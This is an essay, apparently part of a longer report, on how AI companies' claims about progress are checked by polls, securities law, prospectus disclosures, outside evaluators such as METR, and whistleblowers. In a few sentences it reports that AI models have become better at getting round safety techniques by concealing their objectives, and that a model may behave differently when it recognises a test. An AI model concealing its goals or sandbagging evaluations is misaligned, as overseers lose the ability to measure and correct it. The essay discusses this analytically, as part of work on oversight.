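According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and got part of the way with eleven more. OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, then wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained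 the solutions, and "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

Sellke's wording was accurate, but Weil may have misread what Sellke meant, which would make his false post an honest mistake. Even so, the mistake made OpenAI look good, and a short message to Bloom would have prevented it.

Weil's blunder gave readers a reason to distrust OpenAI's announcements about mathematics, but almost no information about how soon a model would prove something new. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search and found papers that an expert had missed. Some commentators nevertheless drew a conclusion about AI itself. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, called the blunder the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier".

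That happened within months. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, Harmonic's proof-writing system, produced a proof of Erdős problem 728. The mathematician Terence Tao described the problem as solved "more or less autonomously". OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof less than eleven months after Olson's column, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

There is little sign that the October mistake slowed mathematicians' recognition of these results. It probably made them more careful. They searched for earlier solutions before crediting an AI with a new one, and a public list that Tao helps to maintain separates new proofs from those later found in the literature. Checking takes time, but it is better than ignoring new claims. After OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, the main dispute was over who deserved credit, not whether the proof was right. Mathematicians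 could check it by computer, so they didn't have to trust OpenAI.

Most people can't check a proof, and some may have dismissed the later announcements because they remembered the earlier one. Any delay this caused would be hard to distinguish from ordinary lack of interest in mathematics.

### Has the public stopped worrying?

If years of failed predictions had produced alarm fatigue, public concern about AI should have fallen, or risen less than it otherwise would have. Polls can test only whether it fell, and only if the question stays the same each time, because wording makes a large difference. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is available. In all five, more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

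The most relevant poll question that has been asked repeatedly is about extinction. In April 2023, less than two weeks after the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. It asked 1,989 adults the same question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports two more for the following year.

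| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The ten-point fall in concern by the end of 2024 could reflect alarm fatigue, but it could also have happened because people heard less about the subject once the open letter was no longer news. Concern then rose again, although nothing had happened to prove the 2023 warnings right.

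Politics explains the latest change in concern about AI better than fatigue does. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals worried about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups had heard many of the same failed predictions. Liberals may have become more worried partly because President Trump had begun promoting fast AI development. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide that month, with 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious.

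McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was again 52 per cent in June 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 but fell from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64. Fatigue might explain that fall, though concern barely changed among people over 65, who had lived through the same predictions.

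Other repeated poll questions show that pessimism about AI rose in 2025 and changed little after that. The share of Americans who expect AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025, and was 46 per cent the following April (YouGov, 2026). The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In the March poll, 51 per cent also said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8 per cent said it was slower. People who felt that executives had repeatedly promised too much too soon would presumably have said slower. In October, Labow (2026) reported that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

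Many people who distrust AI companies still worry about what those companies build. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 73 per cent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least 47 per cent must therefore have held both views, so they did not make the mistake of taking a source's unreliability as evidence that there is no danger. Some may worry more because they distrust the people in charge. Gallup (2026) also found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell slightly in a year, from 31 to 27 per cent.

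Fatigue might affect what people do more than what they believe. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27 per cent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. That is a weak response to such a belief. But the poll can't show that the response was ever stronger, and voters may think there is nothing they can do.

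None of these polls isolates alarm fatigue. Pollsters didn't ask respondents which failed predictions they had heard, and respondents had also seen AI become much more capable. Concern could be rising and still be lower than it would have been without the false alarms. To measure the effect, researchers could show some randomly chosen people a record of failed AI predictions, give everyone the same new warning, and compare the two groups' responses.

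### Why there may be no agreed alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded a research institute devoted to the dangers of advanced AI, thought there would be the opposite problem, with no alarm that everyone recognised. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. The smoke was reported by 75 per cent of students who were alone, but by only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

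Yudkowsky argued that people in a group look to others to see whether to worry, while each tries to appear calm. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than a bell, since most fire alarms are false. But when a bell rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody will look foolish by leaving. He argued that there would be no such alarm for AGI. Researchers would go on disagreeing about how near it was, and people waiting for a signal that made concern respectable would wait until it was too late.

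The essay supports this with cases in which even the inventors did not foresee their success. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and he and his brother Orville flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. These cases show that experts can be wrong until shortly before a breakthrough. But Yudkowsky chose them because the experts had been too pessimistic, and predictions about self-driving cars would have supported the opposite lesson.

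Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in 2021 that fire alarms matter less than Yudkowsky supposed. She argued that people often ignore them, and that groups sometimes respond to a danger without one, because somebody speaks up or because evidence accumulates until staying calm seems stranger than worrying. Events in September 2026 fit her argument fairly well. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, more senior colleagues said publicly that they were worried too, and his announcement may have made it easier for them to speak.

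The AGI announcements of 2026 support Yudkowsky's narrower point. Huang and Greg Brockman both said that AGI, or the AGI era, had arrived, and other executives kept arguing about what the term meant. People leave a building when a fire alarm rings partly because whoever set it off usually has nothing to gain. Huang was selling chips and Brockman was launching a product, so both stood to gain from their announcements.

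## Legal liability and outside testing as checks on what companies say

An executive who announces AGI too early usually risks nothing worse than embarrassment. But under American securities law, investors who lose money by believing a company's false statement can sue it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, can fine it. Outside evaluators who test a model and employees who report what is happening inside the company provide checks that depend less on the company's word. They may tell the public something the company would rather keep quiet.

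### What investors can sue over

The main American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, applies to private companies such as OpenAI as well as to listed ones. An investor who sues under it has to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something material, and that the investor relied on it and lost money because of it.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably care about it. When an event may never happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would affect the company. The Supreme Court adopted this approach in 1988, in a case about understatement. Shareholders had sued Basic, an American manufacturer, because they sold their shares too cheaply after it falsely denied three times that it was discussing a merger. News about AGI could easily be material by this standard, since a 5 per cent chance of doubling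 the value of a $1 trillion company is worth $50 billion to its shareholders. A listed AI company that falsely denied being close to a breakthrough could therefore face a similar suit. Saying nothing would be safer, because the Court held in 2024 that silence breaches the rule only if it makes something else the company said misleading.

Companies usually aren't liable for vague optimism because courts treat it as "puffery", sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. Masayoshi Son's statement that AGI was "coming very, very soon" would probably count as puffery. Opinions are also hard to challenge in court. Under a 2015 Supreme Court decision about prospectuses, which many courts also apply to fraud cases, a company that writes "we believe" is liable if it doesn't hold the belief or if the opinion contains a false fact. It can also be liable for omitting facts that undermine the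 basis investors would assume it had for the opinion. Because there is no agreed test for AGI, an investor would probably need internal messages to show that an executive who announced AGI didn't believe the claim.

Listed companies have further protection when they make forecasts. In 1995 Congress created a "safe harbour" that covers a forecast if it comes with meaningful warnings or if investors can't prove the speaker knew it was false. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed a shareholder suit over Tesla's claims about self-driving cars, partly because some of the claims were about future plans.

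Investors who buy shares in a company's first public offering have an easier case because they don't have to prove that the company knew a statement in its prospectus was false. They can also sue if the prospectus left out a fact that the law required. Congress excluded first public offerings from the safe harbour. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a reason to question the company's claims beforehand. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. At the midpoint, buyers would pay a total of about $61 billion, which is the most they could collectively recover under this rule.

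A company can still phrase its forecasts as opinions, and courts may dismiss a suit over a forecast if the prospectus specifically warned of what went wrong. The SEC also does not vouch for the contents. Anthropic had to state on the cover of its prospectus that no regulator had judged whether the document was accurate.

Statements that executives make elsewhere can end up in the prospectus. In 2004, shortly before Google went public, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders. The law restricts publicity before a company first sells shares to the public, so Google added the interview to its prospectus and took on liability for it. These constraints loosen once a company is listed. The safe harbour will then cover most of Anthropic's forecasts, and its executives may have less to fear from giving a date for transformative AI.

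### Companies that claimed AI they didn't have

AI washing means making false or misleading claims to investors or customers about a company's use of AI. US authorities have brought several cases against it since 2024.

| Company | Claim | What the authorities found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would succeed | It had not built that ability | $225,000 fine |
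| Global Predictions, investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 fine |
| Presto, restaurant technology | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | The vast majority of orders needed human help | Order to stop, no fine |
| Nate, shopping app | AI completed customers' purchases | Workers in the Philippines did it, and the automation rate was effectively zero | Criminal charges against the founder, who had raised over $42 million |
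| DoNotPay, legal service | It offered "the world's first robot lawyer" | It had not tested whether the product matched a human lawyer | $193,000 payment |
| Workado, AI-text detector | It was 98 per cent accurate | It was 53 per cent accurate on general writing | Order to stop, no fine |

In each of these cases, the authorities could compare a claim about a product with what the product did at the time. None of the cases concerned how close anyone was to AGI. The closest to a case about timing may be a June 2025 suit in which Apple shareholders alleged that the company had overstated how soon a more capable version of its Siri assistant would be ready. Even that suit is simpler than one over AGI would be, because Apple had described particular features and customers could see that they hadn't arrived.

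The fines are also too small to discourage a frontier developer. A fine a thousand times larger than Delphia's would be $225 million, less than 0.4 per cent of what one large data centre costs. Prison and private lawsuits are more serious threats, but they work best against lies about what a product does today. An executive who describes the current model truthfully can still exaggerate what the next one will do with little legal risk.

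### Anthropic's prospectus as a test

Investors can sue over what a company writes in its prospectus. Anthropic's lawyers should therefore have toned down its warnings about AI in that document if the warnings were mostly advertising, or made it disclose more if it had been playing down its progress. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June and published the prospectus on 26 October. The table compares what Anthropic wrote in the prospectus and elsewhere about AI speeding up the company's research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced most of the changes in wording.

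| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | *When AI builds itself* | Self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" |
| August | Public risk report | Leading indicators suggest an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Prospectus | It "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had "in the past not identified" one in time, and "may imminently meet" its threshold |
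| 9 November | Safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model has not met the threshold, though the assessment "is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, judging by the models it expects to build |

Anthropic's safety policy sets this threshold for AI that doubles the speed of AI progress. Zinner notes that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. He found no separate announcement that Anthropic had met the threshold, so investors reading an amended prospectus may have learned this before anyone else.

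The law probably influenced these changes. American courts have allowed suits against companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already occurred. Facebook faced one because it warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already done so. Anthropic removed that kind of problem when it changed "may not identify" to "in the past not identified". The SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company after an offering, which may show whether its staff asked for the change.

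But investors may like the idea of a model that can improve itself. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report on the first amendment to the filing, notes that sceptics regard a prospectus as partly promotional, and that talk of such a model may be part of the pitch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads recursive self-improvement, which the filing calls "closing the loop", as the company's core business plan, and says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. The prospectus is at least as bold about self-improvement as the company's blog posts, so liability did not make Anthropic tone down its claims. That is some evidence that the company believes what it says in public on the subject, though a forecast with no date or stated probability doesn't expose it to much risk.

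*Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic also expects AI to transform every sector of the economy in ways "greater than the impact of industrialization". That is close to the usual definition of transformative AI. Anthropic began the sentence with "We believe" and gave no timing except that the change would be rapid, so an investor would struggle to prove it false even in 2040.

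Anthropic's filing was much more guarded about extinction. It attributes the worry that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" to unnamed people inside and outside the company, and the sentence gives no probability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An investor who read only that sentence in the filing would not guess that he thinks the risk is so high. Anthropic's lawyers could reply that his estimate was already in the newspapers, so leaving it out of the prospectus misled nobody.

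Mowshowitz therefore thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company, and that it also plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety. That seems fair to how the filing treats extinction, but less fair to the rest, which discloses risks that few companies would volunteer to potential shareholders. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might therefore become less able to measure how well they were aligned. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, Nolan reports.

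### Why a long list of risks can tell investors little

Anthropic devoted 69,800 of the 240,000 words in its IPO filing to risks, according to Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. Companies often disclose long lists of risks, according to Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida and is cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

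Suppose adding a risk to a prospectus costs a company $10,000 in lawyers' time, and leaving it out would cost $1 billion in lawsuits if the event happened. The company should then list every risk with a probability above 1 in 100,000. A reader who finds a risk listed learns only that the lawyers thought it more likely than that, and can't tell whether its probability is 25 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

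The law gives Anthropic a stronger reason to warn of smaller disasters than of extinction, because survivors of a smaller disaster could sue. The company may warn of extinction because fear of it could hurt the business through new laws or lost customers.

Candour can itself be a legal risk. Chakravorti notes Anthropic's warning to investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". A company that expects this has a reason to be vaguer next time. Chakravorti's larger complaint is that Anthropic describes harm to other people only as a risk to Anthropic. For example, its prospectus mentions overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and never mentions workers losing their skills. This is a limit of prospectuses, which exist to protect people buying shares.

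Changes in wording can reveal much more than length. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared American companies' regular reports from 1995 to 2014 with their earlier ones. Most companies repeated their earlier wording. Those that made large changes did worse afterwards, and an investor who bet against them and bought the others could have beaten the market by up to 1.88 per cent a month. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Investors apparently overlooked these, perhaps because so much of the text stays the same. Anyone who skimmed Anthropic's 94 pages of risks in October without comparing them with the November versions would have missed its most important statement about how close it is to recursive self-improvement.

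SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, went public in June. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written while Anthropic's own filing was still confidential, reports that SpaceX's prospectus revealed a contract for its competitor Anthropic to use xAI's computing power, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month. This disclosure is better evidence of Anthropic's demand for computing power than an interview, because SpaceX would be liable for getting it wrong.

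The contract is also weak evidence that xAI's leaders doubted they were about to build the smarter-than-human AI that Musk had forecast. If they had expected to, they would have had good reason to keep the chips for themselves. But xAI may have had more chips than it could use, or needed the money. SpaceX's share price doesn't help show which explanation is right, because investors are also paying for rockets and satellite internet. Anthropic sells almost nothing but AI, so its share price will be better evidence of what investors believe about AI.

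OpenAI is now expected to go public next year, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If OpenAI announces before then that it has achieved AGI, its lawyers will have to decide whether to repeat the claim in a prospectus and, if so, how to define AGI.

### Checks from outside and inside the company

Securities law mostly works after the damage is done, when people who have lost money sue. Several other checks can work sooner, but most need the company's cooperation.

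| Check | Who pays | Who grants access | What the public sees | Distortion it is best at catching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | The developer, voluntarily | Selected results | Overstated abilities, and understated ones if testers find more than the developer reported |
| Reviews by METR | Donors | The developer | METR's conclusions and whatever evidence the developer doesn't redact | Both |
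| Evaluators embedded in a company | Donors, in METR's case | The developer | The same | Understated progress on unreleased models |
| Confidential reports to regulators | The developer | Nobody, since the developer writes them | Very little | Understated danger, if officials can check |
| Whistleblowers | The employee, who may lose a job, though the SEC can pay awards | Nobody, since the employee already has it | Whatever the law and the employee's contract allow | Both, if somebody has broken a law |

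The AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview confirmed Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at hacking. But Anthropic had invited the tests, and a developer that had exaggerated its model's abilities could have declined them.

Outside testing failed to confirm a claim that OpenAI made in December 2024. The company said that its o3 model could solve more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems written for Epoch AI. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch tested it and got about 10 per cent. OpenAI hadn't necessarily lied. It had said that it used a lot of computing power to get its figure, and Epoch noted that the two tests had used different sets of problems. The released model was also not the one OpenAI had tested in December, so customers couldn't buy the model that had achieved the published score.

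FrontierMath also shows why it matters who funds a benchmark. OpenAI had funded it and had access to most of the problems. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing this funding until OpenAI announced o3, so for about six weeks people who trusted the benchmark didn't know that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch still published the lower score, so the funding didn't secure a favourable result.

Tests can show what a model can do more easily than what it can't. Better prompts or more computing power might bring out an ability that the testers missed, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges in a section on limitations that the company's models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. A low score from an outside tester is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. This makes it harder for outside tests to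 show that a developer has overstated a model's abilities than that it has understated them, unless the developer has claimed a specific score that others can try to reproduce.

### What METR could see at Anthropic and what it could publish

METR's work with Anthropic this year is the fullest example of outsiders checking a frontier developer's account of its own progress. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people using the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The survey did not establish Anthropic's conclusion, but METR accepted it because other tests and the lack of any reports of such automation supported it.

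The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based on a single internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented, but kept all their conclusions. Even an unused veto can influence a review, because reviewers may avoid writing something that would provoke it. The reviewers said they expected different terms in future.

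METR then got much better access. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a total effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR is funded by donations. In late 2025, it was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work (METR, 2025).

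METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of a broad benchmark index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR got only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

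This work also exposed an understatement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but readers would hardly have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2.

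METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. Four days after her post, Anthropic announced that it had, though it based this on what it expected from future models. By then it would have been awkward for Anthropic to keep telling investors that it "may" cross the threshold, whatever its own researchers thought.

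The public can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe most of the missing evidence in general terms. Having to trust METR is better than having to trust Anthropic, but readers must still rely on METR's judgement of evidence that it says had several plausible interpretations.

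The report for which METR had the deepest access was also its most heavily redacted. This may be hard to avoid, because the facts that best show how fast a company is progressing are often the ones its rivals most want. Evaluators who see such facts need to keep them secret, and METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality.

METR also faces pressure because it needs companies' permission to do this work, and a company that disliked one report could refuse to take part in the next. METR has still been willing to criticise Anthropic, but the companies most worth examining may be the ones that never invite outside evaluators. Joint exercises help somewhat, because a company that drops out of a regular one draws attention to itself. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the AI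 agents they use internally. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has also agreed to accept embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, while making other steps to slow AI development conditional on the rest of the industry.

Evaluators also have interests. The AI Security Institute's budget and METR's donations depend on people thinking that advanced AI is powerful and possibly dangerous. That is a reason to prefer tests that others can repeat, though it doesn't discredit the evaluators' results any more than a sales motive discredits Anthropic's.

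### Reports to officials

Companies may be more candid in reports that competitors can't read. In Ding's model, a confidential channel led advanced laboratories to report more of their dangerous findings. California's SB 53 creates a similar channel. Developers must send the state quarterly summaries of internal risks and report any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the state is due to publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the developers.

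SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It addresses understatement much more directly than securities law does, because nobody has to show that an investor lost money. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which protects most people who read an ambiguous test result in their employer's favour. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A developer that could save $200 million by concluding that its model falls short of a threshold would have little to fear from that fine, although the publicity of a court case might do it more harm.

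Officials who receive such reports also need to be able to tell when something is missing. The companies write the reports themselves, and California has no staff inside the laboratories. A regulator would be harder to mislead if it could compare a company's report with an embedded evaluator's findings.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can report things that no outsider would think to ask about, but some AI companies used to make doing so financially risky. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing their shares if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign, even though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them or take back anyone's shares.

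American law protects employees better if they report overstatement than if they report understatement. Someone who tells the SEC that a company is deceiving investors can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties if these exceed $1 million. A $500 million penalty would bring an award of $50 million to $150 million, which might make up for any shares the employee lost. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation but offers no reward. It mainly covers staff who assess or manage safety risks, and they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger or that it has broken the law.

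Being close to AGI is not in itself illegal or a specific danger, so these laws might not protect an engineer who reported that a company's best unreleased model was a year ahead of anything the public knew about. They would also have been a poor fit for Jacob Coxon's warning after he left Anthropic, since he said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety. He was describing what his colleagues believed was coming, and an employee who wants to do that still has to rely mostly on the employer's tolerance.
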